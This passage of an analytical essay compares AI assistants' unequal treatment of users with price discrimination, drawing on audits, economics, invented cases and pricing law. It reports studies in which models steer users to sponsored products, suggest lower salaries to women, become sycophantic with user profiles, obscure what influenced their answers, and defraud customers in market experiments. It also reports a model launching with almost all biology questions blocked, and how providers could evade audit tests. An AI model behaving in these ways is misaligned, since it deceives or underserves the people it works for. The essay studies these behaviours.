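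A dishonest provider can evade such tests. Cai and colleagues found that if a provider uses a quantized model for only 20% of requests, the test flags it no more often than it flags an honest provider. The provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model. *Real Money, Fake Models*, a 2026 study that used the test on unofficial resellers, warns that a pass does not certify a service, because the test covers only the sampled answers. Newer work tries to fill some of these gaps. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) estimates what share of requests a reseller diverts to another model, and *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) concerns whether customers get the amount of reasoning they pay for.

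Cai and colleagues suggest a stronger remedy, secure hardware that proves to the customer which model is running. In their trial with 64 simultaneous requests, it reduced the amount of text the system could produce by less than 3%. Customers would have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and providers would have to agree to use the hardware. The proof would also need to cover the software that assembles the model's input, since a provider can weaken an answer by changing the prompt without changing the model.

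All these tests miss treatment that depends on the account. If a provider gave a weaker model only to accounts that seemed to be in China, an auditor in Boston would find nothing wrong. Instead of using a trusted copy, the auditor could compare the answers two accounts get, which would work even for a model that only its provider can run. But a new account has no history, and Hannak and colleagues found price differences among real shoppers that they could not reproduce with artificial accounts. Auditors could recruit real users, as that study did, but many answers would then differ because the assistant's memory tailors them to each user, which users might welcome. An auditor who opens hundreds of accounts with invented identities may also look like a fraudster to the provider.

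### What only the provider can see

An outsider sees a request and an answer. The provider can also log the full text the model received (including the system prompt and any stored notes), which model answered, whether a classifier flagged the request, and whether the user was part of a random test. Only the provider can count how often these things happen to different groups of users. Researchers who test a model through its developer interface may not be studying what ordinary users get, because the provider's app can add its own instructions and filters.

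Notices give part of this information to the person affected. They also let outside testers tell which answers came from Fable 5 and which came from a fallback. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that on a set of tasks called Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself, and the pass rate was 17.6% on those its safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The diverted tasks may have been harder or easier than the rest, so the gap does not measure exactly what users lost. If the restriction had been hidden, testers would have seen only the combined pass rate of 22.0%. Notices cannot cover implicit personalization, because the provider does not know when it has occurred.

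Published fallback rates show how common a restriction is. At launch, Anthropic reported that Fable 5's visible safeguards affected less than 5% of sessions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) reported that an update had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own testing. It also acknowledged that the model had launched with almost all biology questions blocked. A low average can hide a much higher rate for nurses or biology students, so rates broken down by subject, language, country and type of account would be more useful, although outsiders would still have to trust the provider's figures.

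Audit access could provide that check. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), outside evaluators already test different versions of its models, including some not trained to refuse harmful requests. That work is mainly about severe risks, but similar access would let an auditor run the same request with and without a restriction, and compare false positives between groups. Such audits would require protecting users' private conversations and limiting the publication of details that would help people evade the safeguards. An auditor chosen and paid by the provider may also be reluctant to embarrass it.

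Access to a company's models and conversation logs would also help an auditor detect differences in treatment that the company didn't intend, although the logs wouldn't show what a model had inferred about a user. The auditor could rerun real conversations with one cue changed, as OpenAI's researchers did with names, and check whether changing a user's dialect, location or stored memories affects the responses more than changing the name does.

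## Why an answer is not a price

Even a perfect audit would establish only that an assistant treats two users differently. Whether the history of pricing helps to predict such differences, and whether they matter as much, depends on how closely an answer resembles a price. The argument from precedent has four premises:

1. Providers can sort their users.
2. Users differ in how much they are worth to the provider.
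3. Providers can vary the output without users being able to compare what they get.
4. Varying the output pays.

The conclusion is that providers will tailor outputs against their users' interests.

### Testing the premises

Tests on real conversations suggest that models are often bad at guessing who they are talking to, which counts against the first premise. But a provider doesn't have to rely on one conversation, and what a user can afford may be easier to work out than their ethnicity. Priyanshu and colleagues limited how many of a user's emails an assistant could open before it recommended a flight. When the assistants could see only subject lines, none of the 13 models treated rich and poor users significantly differently. When Gemini 2.5 Flash could open two emails, it opened the two about money in 97% of trials, and recommended rich users flights that cost $175 more. Hiding a single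 fact did not reliably help. When GPT-5.5 could not see users' jobs, its gap in insurance costs was 40% larger, perhaps because it relied more on the financial details it could still see. The premise probably holds for people who connect their email or keep one account for years, but it is doubtful for someone who asks a single anonymous question.

The second premise is plainly true of shoppers, since some would pay more than others. Subscribers on the same plan all pay the same fee, so they differ mostly in how much computing power they use, how likely they are to cancel and, if the provider earns commission or sells ads, what they buy. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) asked people about the chatbots they use, and 55% to 60% of paying users said they would change their behaviour if the price rose by 25%. People may not do what they expect to do, but this suggests that some subscribers are much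 easier to lose than others. So users differ in value, though not always in the way the precedent suggests. On a flat fee, the least profitable customers are the heaviest users, whether they are rich or poor. A provider that wanted to save money by lowering quality would have most reason to start with them, and they are probably the most likely to notice.

The third premise holds up better against its objection than the others do against theirs. The objection is that anyone can copy an answer and show it to a friend in seconds. But two people seldom ask the same question, and even auditors struggle to tell a real difference from chance. Users also cannot rely on the assistant's explanation of its answers. *Stereotype or Personalization?* (Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues, 2025) found that models made racially stereotyped recommendations whether users stated their identity or only hinted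 at it, and that the models' replies obscured this influence when users asked about it.

The fourth premise is the weakest. A shop that charges someone 80 cents more for eggs earns 80 cents more. A provider that gives a subscriber a worse answer saves a little computing power at most, and may lose the subscription to a rival. *Beyond Benchmarks* notes that good free services, such as DeepSeek's, limit what others can charge. The best reply is that users leave only over faults they notice. A tenant who believes a wrong answer about their rights has no reason to switch. A provider can also profit from bad advice when it takes a share of what the user spends. So the premise holds for a travel site's sales assistant, but mostly fails for a subscription service that answers a question about history.

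Even if all four premises were true, the conclusion would not follow, because tailoring can be profitable without hurting anyone. When a seller raises one buyer's price, the extra dollar it earns is a dollar that buyer loses. But an AI provider can earn more by giving people answers that suit them better, so that they keep using the assistant.

People may keep using an assistant whose answers do them no good. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models with and without a profile of the user. With the profile, GPT-5.4's score for including useful items in its answers fell from 87 to 34. Its score on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, worsened from 76 to 10. An assistant that tries only to please its users could therefore work against their interests.

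### No common ranking and no obvious baseline

Everyone would rather pay less for the same eggs, so anyone who sees two prices knows which shopper got the better deal. People don't agree in this way about which answer is better. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, analysed about 115,000 votes from Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and pick the better one. The average voter slightly preferred answers with a table and answers with emoji, but an estimated 42% preferred answers without a table and 46% disliked emoji.

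The researchers then simulated how well ten models would suit people with these tastes. For 53% of users, the best model was not the one that suited the average user best. Choosing among the ten answers by both user and question beat the best single model 65% of the time, compared with 54% when choosing by question alone. These are predictions from past votes, and no real users tried the system. But they suggest that most of the benefit of choosing between models comes from knowing the user, and a shopper would want to keep that knowledge from a shop.

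Accuracy is closer to price, because nearly everyone wants more of it. It affected the votes more than any other feature. In 73% of cases, the average voter picked an answer that scored 7 out of 10 for accuracy over an otherwise similar one that scored 3. An auditor can therefore call a less accurate answer worse without knowing who received it, but cannot do the same for a shorter or more formal one. About 16% of voters seemed to give accuracy no weight, but they probably did not want false answers. They may have failed to spot them, or the AI model that scored the answers may have been wrong.

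The obvious alternative to price discrimination is to charge everyone the same, but giving everyone the same answer can serve them all badly. Suppose a nine-year-old and a doctor both ask what happens when someone swallows too many painkillers. The doctor wants to know about symptoms, blood tests and treatment. The child needs to hear that an overdose can be dangerous even if the person feels fine, and that they should tell an adult and call an ambulance now. An answer written for both would leave out detail the doctor needs and still be too hard for the child to follow.

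*Safe for Whom?* (2025) suggests that safety tests can miss answers that look safe for people in general but are unsafe for the person who asked. Evaluators gave chatbots' answers lower safety scores when they knew the user's circumstances, and the drop was largest for highly vulnerable users. Adding realistic personal details to the questions improved the answers to these users only slightly.

Treating groups identically can also make answers wrong. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) argues that fairness research has focused too much on identical treatment, though it accepts that treating groups differently in the wrong situation is unfair discrimination. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) warns that a rigid rule of equal treatment can cause models to make serious factual errors. For example, an assistant that ignored age would have to give teenagers and adults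 the same advice about drugs for quitting smoking.

A better baseline is the answer that a competent adviser with nothing to sell would give this user. It is harder to apply than "the same price for everyone", because people will disagree about what the adviser would say. An assistant can reduce the guesswork by asking the user questions. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) uses a mathematical model of two groups with opposing tastes, in which each question reduces the user's goodwill toward the assistant. In the model, asking more questions lets the assistant fit its answers to users better and narrows the gap in how well it serves different users. A shop could not set prices this way, because customers would understate what they were willing to pay.

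Answers have no common ranking and no uniform baseline, so unequal answers do not by themselves show that anyone has lost out. This weakens the precedent and makes bad treatment harder to police. A regulator can order a shop to charge everyone the same price, but has no equally simple order to give an AI provider.

### Errors that users cannot see

Economists classify goods partly by when a buyer can judge them. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, gives the examples of clothes, which people can inspect before paying, and wine, which they can judge once they drink it. A credence good is one whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, by Darby and Karni (1973), introduced the idea, with repairs as a typical example. A driver whose car works again does not know whether it needed all the parts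 on the bill.

*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) describes three ways a dishonest seller can use this advantage. A garage can overtreat by replacing an engine that needed only an adjustment, undertreat by adjusting an engine that needed replacing, or overcharge by making an adjustment and billing for a new engine. Overtreatment wastes an engine, and undertreatment leaves the customer with a broken car. Overcharging, at least at first, only moves money from the customer to the garage.

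*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) gives an example of how large the waste can be. Half the customers have a big problem and half have a small one, and a cure is worth 10 points to either. A thorough treatment costs the seller 6 points and always works. A cheap one costs 2 points and cures only small problems. If sellers always choose the right treatment, they spend an average of 4 points per customer, so the average combined gain of buyer and seller is 10 − 4 = 6. If they give everyone the cheap treatment, it cures only half the customers, and the average combined gain is 5 − 2 = 3.

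In theory, selfish sellers will do this if customers cannot check the treatment and have no claim against the seller when it fails. Competition still pushes the price down to 3 points, which leaves sellers 1 point and customers 2 on average. It does not improve the treatment, however, because customers can compare prices but not treatments.

Users cannot easily check much of what assistants tell them. Someone who gets a piece of code can run it, but someone who follows advice about a pension may not learn for decades whether it was sound, if ever. A shopper who sees eggs at $4.79 can decide not to buy them, but a user cannot reject an error they don't recognize. This makes unequal treatment by assistants more concerning than unequal prices, and it gives less reason to expect competition to maintain quality.

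Sellers of credence goods may also choose their victims differently. In an experiment with taxis in Athens (Oxford University Press, 2013), passengers posed as locals, as Greeks from elsewhere or as foreigners. Drivers hardly ever took locals on a detour, and passengers who seemed not to know the city got detours about twice as long on average. Drivers overcharged about one foreigner in five, compared with one in 20 of the other passengers. Passengers' apparent wealth seemed to make no difference. Dulleck and Kerschbamer mention a Swiss study with a similar result, in which the average person was a third more likely than doctors and their families to have one of seven major operations. If assistants followed this pattern, the users most at risk would be those who know least about the subject, whatever their income.

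Economic theory gives some reason to expect advice to vary between customers. Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that a single seller who could charge each customer a personal price would advise everybody honestly and profit through the price. A seller who cannot tell customers apart may diagnose some of them properly and sell the rest the expensive treatment without a proper diagnosis. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Konovalov (2023), in *Too Much or Too Little?*, conclude that discrimination in such markets concerns the amount of advice. Some customers get too much service if people differ mainly in the expected cost of solving their problem, and too little if they differ mainly in how much they gain from a solution.

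These models describe sellers that earn more by treating customers one way than another. They fit a travel site with a sponsored airline, but not an assistant that charges only a monthly fee, because that assistant earns nothing extra by sending a healthy user to a doctor.

Experiments with AI sellers are discouraging, though they too tested sellers and not general assistants. In Erlei's experiments, language models playing the expert earned considerably more than human experts, at the customers' expense. Disclosure helped a great deal. When customers could see the goals that human experts had chosen for their models, experts who had chosen considerate goals won business from selfish ones. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), AI customers dealt with AI experts over several rounds, but the experts still got away with widespread fraud because the customers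 looked mostly at the price. People who rely on their own assistant for protection when dealing with a company's assistant may therefore find that it misses poor quality.

### A shop and an adviser

People know that a shop wants their money, but an assistant presents itself as acting for the user, who then has less reason to be on guard and more reason to confide in it. Wu and colleagues argue that the word "assistant" implies cooperation, and judge models by the philosopher Paul Grice's rules for cooperative conversation, which require speakers to be truthful, informative, relevant and clear. An assistant can break these rules without lying. The researchers found no false statements about a flight's cost, duration or stops, even from models that often hid the sponsorship.

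Telling a model whose interests to serve did not always work. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time even when instructed to act only in the customer's interest. Many other models did shift towards the customer's interest, although some still gave the sponsor considerable weight.

That assistant worked for a booking site, so a wary customer might have expected some bias. Priyanshu and colleagues studied assistants that work for the buyer. They call the steering they found "adversarial delegation" because the private information that makes an assistant useful also lets it act against the person who supplied it.

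Two results suggest that providers can avoid the problem. Most of the more capable models showed almost no gap when the user set a maximum price in dollars. GPT-5-nano found the financial information in users' emails but did not seem to use it in its recommendations.

A provider that sells trustworthy advice has more to lose from a scandal than a shop that overcharges, so it has some reason to treat users better than sellers have treated customers. But any betrayal by an adviser is also worse, because a user who has delegated the whole decision may never see the alternatives, while a customer who distrusts a shop can look elsewhere before buying.

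### Losses without a winner, and answers without resale

A higher price mostly moves money from a buyer to a seller, although some value is lost when people stop buying. A false answer can harm the user and benefit nobody. Many bad answers therefore fall outside the economics of price discrimination, though they are no less of a problem. ZipRecruiter measured how much it earned from personalized prices, but a provider that gains nothing from an error may never look for it. Amazon could refund its DVD customers, but it is harder to work out how much to pay someone who missed out on a benefit because an assistant wrongly told them they did not qualify.

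Resale, which limits price discrimination, also works differently for answers. Answers are easy to copy, so a provider that gave free users a poor explanation of compound interest would achieve little if one subscriber posted a good one online. But an answer about one person's mortgage, symptoms or employment contract rarely fits anybody else. Copying therefore protects users least on personal questions, where mistakes tend to do more harm. A free user with a personal question would need access to the better service, for example through a friend's account, and providers try harder to prevent people from sharing accounts than from sharing answers.

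### Four cases

Some differences between answers are plainly reasonable and others are not. To tell them apart, we can take four invented cases and ask whether the difference in each comes from what the user needs, what they pay, the risk of harm or who they are.

#### A nurse and a layperson ask about a dose

A nurse and a layperson ask how much of a sedative to give an elderly patient. The assistant gives the nurse the usual range and explains how to adjust it for weak kidneys. It tells the layperson to call a pharmacist and lists the signs of an overdose.

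Need and risk explain most of this difference, and real models do something similar. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) presented 41 models with the same mental health cases from the viewpoint of a clinician, a caregiver or a patient. The models suggested consulting a professional in 95% of their replies to caregivers and patients, but in only 66% of their replies to clinicians, and 58% when clinicians asked about medication. Similarly, a doctor quoted in *Between Knowledge and Care* (2026), a study of AI advice on diabetes, does not mind patients bringing AI printouts to the clinic but cannot accept an AI telling a patient to adjust their insulin.

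The justification has limits. Anyone can claim to be a nurse, so untrained people can get the fuller answer too. A woman looking after her father at night may need the number as much as a nurse does. Neither need nor risk would justify leaving the signs of an overdose out of the layperson's answer.

#### A woman gets a lower salary suggestion

An AI assistant can advise a woman to request a lower salary than a man with the same qualifications. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026) tested this with 80,000 requests to four models, using only names and pronouns to signal gender. All four suggested lower salaries for women. The average gap was $1,594 for Llama 3.3 70B and $15,915 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Llama 3 favoured women in an earlier test, so even the direction of the gap evidently depends on the model and the method.

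The models also ranked 25 things a candidate might negotiate. They ranked remote work and parental leave higher for women, and company shares and relocation help higher for men, although the requests included nothing about children or preferences. These rankings are harder to judge than the salary advice, because some women would welcome them, whereas hardly anyone wants to be paid less.

The woman was advised to ask for a lower salary because of her identity. She paid no less for the advice, and nothing suggested that she needed less money. An adviser who believed that employers react badly to women who ask for more could tell her about that risk and let her decide. If she asks for less and gets it, her employer keeps the difference. The provider earns nothing from it, so this is not price discrimination.

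#### A free user gets a shorter answer

A subscriber and a free user each ask whether they can take two common medicines together. Both get true answers, but the free user's is shorter because they don't pay. Of the four cases, this is the closest to ordinary price discrimination, with the short answer as a damaged good.

A shorter answer may save the provider money, and some people would choose it anyway, although Fradkin and colleagues estimate that only 9% of users prefer shorter answers when everything else is equal. Whether a shorter answer is acceptable depends on what the provider cuts. The free user loses little if it omits the history of the two drugs. But if it omits a warning for people with kidney disease, which would cost the provider almost nothing to include, a user with kidney disease may come to harm even if every remaining sentence is true. That user cannot see that the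 warning is missing, whereas people who bought IBM's slower printer could see how slowly it printed.

#### Two voters get different facts

Two voters, one liberal and one conservative, ask an AI assistant whether climate change is making extreme weather more frequent. The assistant tells the liberal yes and the conservative no.

Kearney and colleagues included questions like this in their test of Llama 3 and Qwen3. Both models leaned more towards the answer associated with liberals when the user was Hispanic, female or non-binary than when the user was White or male. They leaned more towards the conservative answer when the user was older, or was Black rather than White. The researchers tested whether the answers were consistent, not whether they were correct. They counted even small shifts in probability, so the invented case is more extreme than what they found.

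A difference in need could justify a different explanation. If one voter doubts the temperature records, the assistant can begin with how scientists check them, then report the same evidence it would give anyone else. But neither need nor risk justifies giving the voters contradictory facts, and both may pay the same fee. Their political identity explains the difference in answers, perhaps along with the provider's interest in keeping customers who like to hear that they are right.

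Neither voter is likely to complain, because each gets an answer that sounds plausible. The harm also reaches people who have never used the assistant, because the result of an election affects everyone, whereas a shop that overcharges one customer doesn't harm the others.

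## What users are owed: fairness arguments and the law

Business ethicists disagree about whether it is wrong to charge people different prices for the same thing, and since 2025 several US states and cities have restricted the practice. The ethicists and lawmakers were mostly thinking of shops, so their arguments and rules only partly fit AI assistants.

### Is it unfair to charge people different prices?

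Elegido (2011), in *The Ethics of Price Discrimination*, argues that price discrimination is not inherently unfair, partly because some products could not exist at a single price. Suppose a village clinic costs $1,000 a week to run, and each week five patients would pay $150 for a visit and ten would pay $30. Charging everyone $150 would bring in $750, and charging everyone $30 would bring in $450, so the clinic would close at either price. If it charged the first group $150 and the second $30, it would earn $1,050 and stay open. Even where a single price would work, Elegido argues, nobody is wronged merely because someone else gets a better deal. The National Retail Federation now cites this argument in court, in its *Brief and Special Appendix for Plaintiff-Appellant* (2026).

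On this view, a free user has no grounds for complaint merely because a subscriber gets a longer answer, especially if subscriptions pay for the free plan. But the argument depends on every buyer gaining something from the deal. A tenant who acts on a false answer may end up worse off than if they had never asked, and the provider can't defend that answer by pointing out that another tenant got a true one.

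Moriarty (2021), in *Why Online Personalized Pricing Is Unfair*, objects to the way personalized prices divide the gains from a sale. If a coat costs a shop $40 and a shopper values it at $100, the sale creates $60 of value. A shop that knows the shopper would pay up to $100 can take all $60, which Moriarty considers an unfairly large share. A fair share is hard to define, and the objection is weaker where sellers compete, since personal prices halved the shops' profits in Thisse and Vives's model. The objection applies well to a travel site that steers a well-off customer to the more expensive of two equally good flights, but it has little bearing on a wrong answer that earns the provider nothing.

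Coker and Izaret (2021) argue in *Progressive Pricing* that personalized prices could make markets fairer by rising with people's ability to pay, since ten dollars matters less to a surgeon than to a cleaner. But profit-seeking sellers charge more to people who are unlikely to leave, and Staples's prices showed that these people are not always rich. The argument also applies poorly to AI assistants' answers, because giving the surgeon worse advice doesn't help the cleaner. The nearest equivalent is a good free plan funded by subscribers.

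Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1986) studied what the public considers fair. For *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking*, they described business decisions to residents of Toronto and Vancouver by telephone:

- 82% thought it unfair for a hardware shop to raise the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a snowstorm.
- 79% accepted a grocer passing on a higher wholesale price for lettuce.
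- 91% thought it unfair for a landlord to add $40 to a tenant's monthly rent after learning that the tenant had taken a job nearby and was unlikely to move.

The landlord was following the inverse-elasticity rule, and almost everyone disapproved. Kahneman and colleagues concluded that people compare a deal with a "reference transaction", usually the terms they are used to. People consider it fair for a firm to protect its profit when costs rise, but not to increase it by exploiting a customer's situation.

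Subscribers who think this way would probably accept tighter limits when computing power becomes more expensive, but they would object if a provider quietly weakened its model for people who had come to depend on it. Opinion polls cannot settle what is right, though. The reference point people use to judge fairness also changes, since Kahneman and colleagues observed that people tend to eventually accept any stable state of affairs.

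### The FTC's proposed policy

The FTC has proposed a legal test that also depends on what customers are used to. According to WilmerHale's *FTC Issues Proposed Policy Statement on Personalized Pricing* (2026), the agency voted 2–0 on 19 August 2026 to invite comments on the proposal.

The test is whether consumers reasonably expect that their personal data will not affect the price. If they do, the FTC wants a business that personalizes the price to disclose clearly and conspicuously that the price is personalized, on what basis, and what types of data it used. A business that failed to do this would probably violate Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices. Telling a customer that a price is "specially selected" would not be enough. The agency would probably accept a notice that the price reflects the customer's estimated willingness to pay, based on past purchases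 through the same account.

Because customers already expect them, the proposal excludes some price differences, such as fares that rise with demand, prices that vary between regions, and insurance and credit rates that depend on the individual.

The FTC's examples of prices that would need disclosure include a hotel that charges more because it believes a guest is travelling to a funeral, and a taxi app that charges more because the user has no competing app installed. Most of the customers in its examples have few alternatives, so they are more like the Canadian tenant than a rich shopper.

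The FTC's proposed policy would not bind anyone, so the agency would still have to prove in each case that a company broke an existing law. Congress has not given the FTC the power to ban personalized pricing outright, and the FTC declines to say whether a fully disclosed personal price could still be unfair.

Comments on the proposed policy were due by 18 September, according to Steptoe's *I Always Feel Like Somebody's Watching Me*, and the FTC does not appear to have adopted it by early December. Smalley (2026) reports in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* that the agency ordered nine companies in October, including Uber, Walmart and Target, to explain how they use personal data to set prices and pay.

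A test based on expectations may also weaken over time. If personalized prices became common and shoppers learned to expect them, a shop that did not disclose them would no longer be misleading anyone.

### What users of assistants expect

The proposal covers prices, but its test is also useful for thinking about answers. People do not expect an assistant to give everyone the same answer, so a provider does not mislead anyone by giving a nurse more detail about a dose than it gives a layperson.

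Users expect an answer from the model they selected, working normally. A provider that secretly substitutes a weaker model or holds the selected one back defeats that expectation, much as a shop defeats its customers' expectations when it secretly charges them personal prices. To match the FTC's three disclosures, the provider would tell users that a different model answered, why, and what information led to the switch. Anthropic makes the first disclosure in its notices about Fable 5. The third is harder because a precise explanation could teach people how to evade a safeguard. Shops have a weaker excuse for secrecy, since a shopper who avoids a higher price endangers nobody.

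Most people probably also expect that their spelling or schooling will not make a science answer less accurate. Notices cannot cover this sort of difference, but a provider could publish the results of audits for it.

### What the pricing laws require

The table shows the main rules as of early December 2026, based mostly on Smalley, on Holland & Knight (2026) and on *NYC Council Introduction 891* (2026) from the bill tracker intro.nyc.

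| Place | Type of rule | Status |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Disclosure | Applies since May 2022 |
| New York State, 2025 act | Disclosure | Upheld in October 2025; under appeal |
| New Jersey | Ban | Signed in July 2026 |
| Maryland and Connecticut | Bans | Due to take effect in October 2026 |
| Seattle | Ban | Signed in October 2026 |
| New York State, One Fair Price Act | Ban | Passed in June 2026; still unsigned in mid-November |
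| New York City | Ban | Passed on 12 November 2026; awaiting the mayor's signature |

New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act applies when a business uses an algorithm and personal data to set the price of a specific good or service. The business must print "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA." beside the price. Personal data means anything that someone could reasonably link to a particular consumer or device. Each violation can cost up to $1,000. The act exempts insurers and some financial institutions, and it does not require the notice when a business offers existing subscribers a price below their contract price. The notice does not identify the data or explain how it affected the price, so a business could comply with the act and still fall short of the FTC's proposal.

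The National Retail Federation sued before the act took effect. It argued that the notice would make customers think a shop had used their income or health records to raise a price, when it might only have discounted shoes they had left in an online basket. Judge Jed Rakoff dismissed the case in October 2025, reasoning that the notice is accurate whenever the law requires it and that retailers can add their own explanation. The Federation appealed. The Washington Legal Foundation supported it by asking the appeal court to strike down the act (*WLF Asks Second Circuit to Strike Down Algorithm-Phobic New York Disclaimer Law*, 2026), while the privacy group EPIC (2026) filed a brief defending the act. The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

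The Federation also told the court that pricing algorithms lower prices overall, citing studies of airlines and restaurant delivery. Both studies concern dynamic pricing, so they are weak evidence about prices that depend on the buyer's personal data.

The bans differ in how states enforce them. According to Forkast, New Jersey's law exposes businesses to triple damages and penalties of up to $50,000 per violation. ABC7 New York's *New law aims to make groceries more affordable in New Jersey* (2026) calls it one of the strongest bans in the country. New York's One Fair Price Act would leave enforcement to the attorney general and local governments and take effect 180 days after the governor signed it. Smalley reports that its supporters fear the governor will weaken it first.

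New York City's bill passed by 44 votes to 5. It defines surveillance pricing as using an algorithm and personal data to offer customers different prices for the same goods or services. It allows genuine discounts and sets a maximum penalty of $1,000 per violation. The council cited a whistleblower's claim that a taxi app charged people more when their phone batteries were low, although Smalley notes that public evidence of surveillance pricing is limited.

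California's legislature considered a ban, Assembly Bill 446, but Smalley did not include California in a November list of states that have one. WilmerHale reports that the state's attorney general is instead examining how its existing privacy act applies.

Article 6(1)(ea) of the European Union's Consumer Rights Directive requires online sellers to tell customers, before they buy, if "the price was personalised on the basis of automated decision-making". As with New York's notice, the seller does not have to identify the data or say whether the customer is paying more. The rule does not cover dynamic pricing that follows demand without using personal data.

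### Bans, disclosure and discounts

Supporters of bans argue that disclosure leaves an unfair practice in place. EPIC's *2026 NYC 891 Surveillance Pricing Testimony* (2026) calls surveillance pricing inherently unfair. George Slover, of the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Smalley that shoppers lose the advantage of being essentially anonymous when a seller sets its price. Disclosure is also most useful to people who can shop elsewhere. Most of the customers in the FTC's examples cannot, and a notice does not help someone who has to get to a funeral.

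Opponents argue that bans will end discounts. The technology trade group NetChoice told New York's city council that the proposed definitions would cover everyday personalized offers that make groceries cheaper. In its *Partnership Testimony on Surveillance Pricing*, the Partnership for New York City predicted that businesses facing different city and state rules would abandon all pricing based on customer data in New York.

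ZipRecruiter's experiment suggests that this risk is real. If the company replaced personal prices with the most profitable single price, most employers would pay more, but employers as a whole would be better off. The stakes for both sides are uncertain. The retail analyst Neil Saunders said in Marketplace's *Why bans on surveillance pricing are gaining traction* (2026) that surveillance pricing was not yet widespread among mainstream retailers, but that shoppers would find it very hard to detect.

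Lawmakers have tried to protect discounts by exempting them, which creates a loophole. A company that wants to charge one group $50 and another $30 can set a list price of $50 and send the second group a $20 coupon. Customers may also object less when a price difference is presented as a discount. In the Canadian survey, 71% thought it unfair for a car dealer to charge $200 above the list price during a shortage, but 58% found it acceptable for a dealer to end a $200 discount. New York City's council says discounts must be "legitimate and transparent", which is easy to check for an advertised student discount and much harder for a coupon that only one person sees.

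Bans on personal prices could also encourage assistants' providers to vary their service terms instead.

Banning assistants from using personal data would make their advice worse, and requiring a warning on every answer that used such data would produce so many warnings that people would stop reading them. More specific notices would be more useful. For example, an assistant could tell users when a company paid for a recommendation, when a weaker model answered, or when the reply drew on a stored note about them.

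### How far the pricing laws reach

The pricing laws clearly cover the price of an assistant. If a provider used personal data to set someone's monthly fee, it would have to tell them so in New York State and the European Union, and would probably break the bans elsewhere. Steptoe adds that the FTC seems to regard personalization as a material fact about a subscription, and that a separate federal law requires online subscription sellers to disclose such facts. But New York's exemption for existing subscribers would apparently let a provider offer a cheaper month only to those it expected to cancel, without disclosing that it had used their data.

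Service terms are a harder case. Suppose two people pay $20 for the same plan and the provider secretly gives one of them half as much usage as the other. That person pays twice as much per request, so a lawyer could argue that the two face different prices for the same service. This argument is untested, and the provider would reply that both pay $20.

These laws do not apply to an assistant's answers, because an answer has no price of its own. They also do not apply to steering users toward particular products, because each product's price stays the same for everyone.

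A law's reach also depends on how it defines data. The version of New York City's bill that EPIC commented on covered personal data "collected through surveillance technology". NetChoice said this technology included sensors, device tracking and records of web browsing. A user who tells a chatbot about their divorce has volunteered the information, so a provider might have argued that the bill did not apply. EPIC asked the council to remove the phrase.

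### Deception, equal treatment and data protection

Older, more general laws may cover some of what the pricing laws miss. Courts have barely begun to consider how these laws apply when an assistant answers users differently, so the interpretations here are untested except where a decided case is cited.

Under Section 5 of the FTC Act, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decisions. The FTC does not have to prove intent. Prosecutors have already used deception law against prices that depend on location. Smalley reports that Target paid $5 million in 2022 to settle a case in which Californian prosecutors accused it of showing customers lower prices in the car park than in the shop.

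The strongest case against an assistant's provider would be over a secret change of model, since people choose and pay for a plan partly because of the models it includes. Anthropic did announce its original restriction on Fable 5, but in an inconspicuous passage of a 319-page document. A provider would also be vulnerable if its assistant presented a sponsored flight as the best choice for the customer. European law forbids sellers to hide paid placement in search results, though a court would have to decide whether a chatbot's recommendation counts as a search result.

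Deception law fits implicit personalization less well, because providers seldom promise that every group will get equally good answers. The FTC could instead call the practice unfair, but it would have to show a substantial injury that users could not reasonably avoid and that benefits did not outweigh. Users cannot avoid an error they do not notice, but the injury may be hard to prove. A $360 difference in a suggested salary is weak evidence of substantial injury, though the gap of almost $16,000 that Born and colleagues measured in one model is stronger.

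**Equal treatment.** European directives forbid sex and race discrimination in the supply of goods and services. They do not require proof of intent, and they cover neutral rules that put one group at a particular disadvantage without good reason. Accurate statistics are not always a defence. In the *Test-Achats* case of 2011, the EU's highest court struck down an exception that let insurers charge men and women different premiums based on real differences in risk. On that reasoning, an AI provider could not easily defend suggesting lower salaries to women on the grounds that women earn less on average. But the sex discrimination directive excludes the content of media and advertising, and a provider might claim that its answers are media content.

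American law is patchier. The main federal ban on discrimination by businesses open to the public covers places such as hotels and restaurants, and does not mention sex. Another federal law forbids race discrimination in contracts, but only if it is intentional. California's Unruh Act covers businesses of every kind, and the state's supreme court applied it in 1985 to a car wash that gave women a discount on "Ladies' Day". The Act also generally requires intent, which would be hard to prove when nobody chose how the model behaves. A claimant might have a better case if the provider had ignored an audit that revealed the problem.

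Housing law may offer a closer precedent. US law forbids estate agents to steer buyers towards or away from neighbourhoods because of the buyers' race. In *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), the Supreme Court let a Black tester sue after an agent falsely told her that no flats were available, even though she had never intended to rent one. Her test was in effect a counterfactual audit. Kantharuban and colleagues found that models' recommendations can reflect racial stereotypes. Courts may have to decide whether an assistant that suggests neighbourhoods has the same duties as an estate agent.

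Many of the differences researchers have documented would fall outside these laws anyway. Education, income and political opinion are mostly not protected traits, so a poorly educated user who gets a less accurate answer would usually need some other legal claim.

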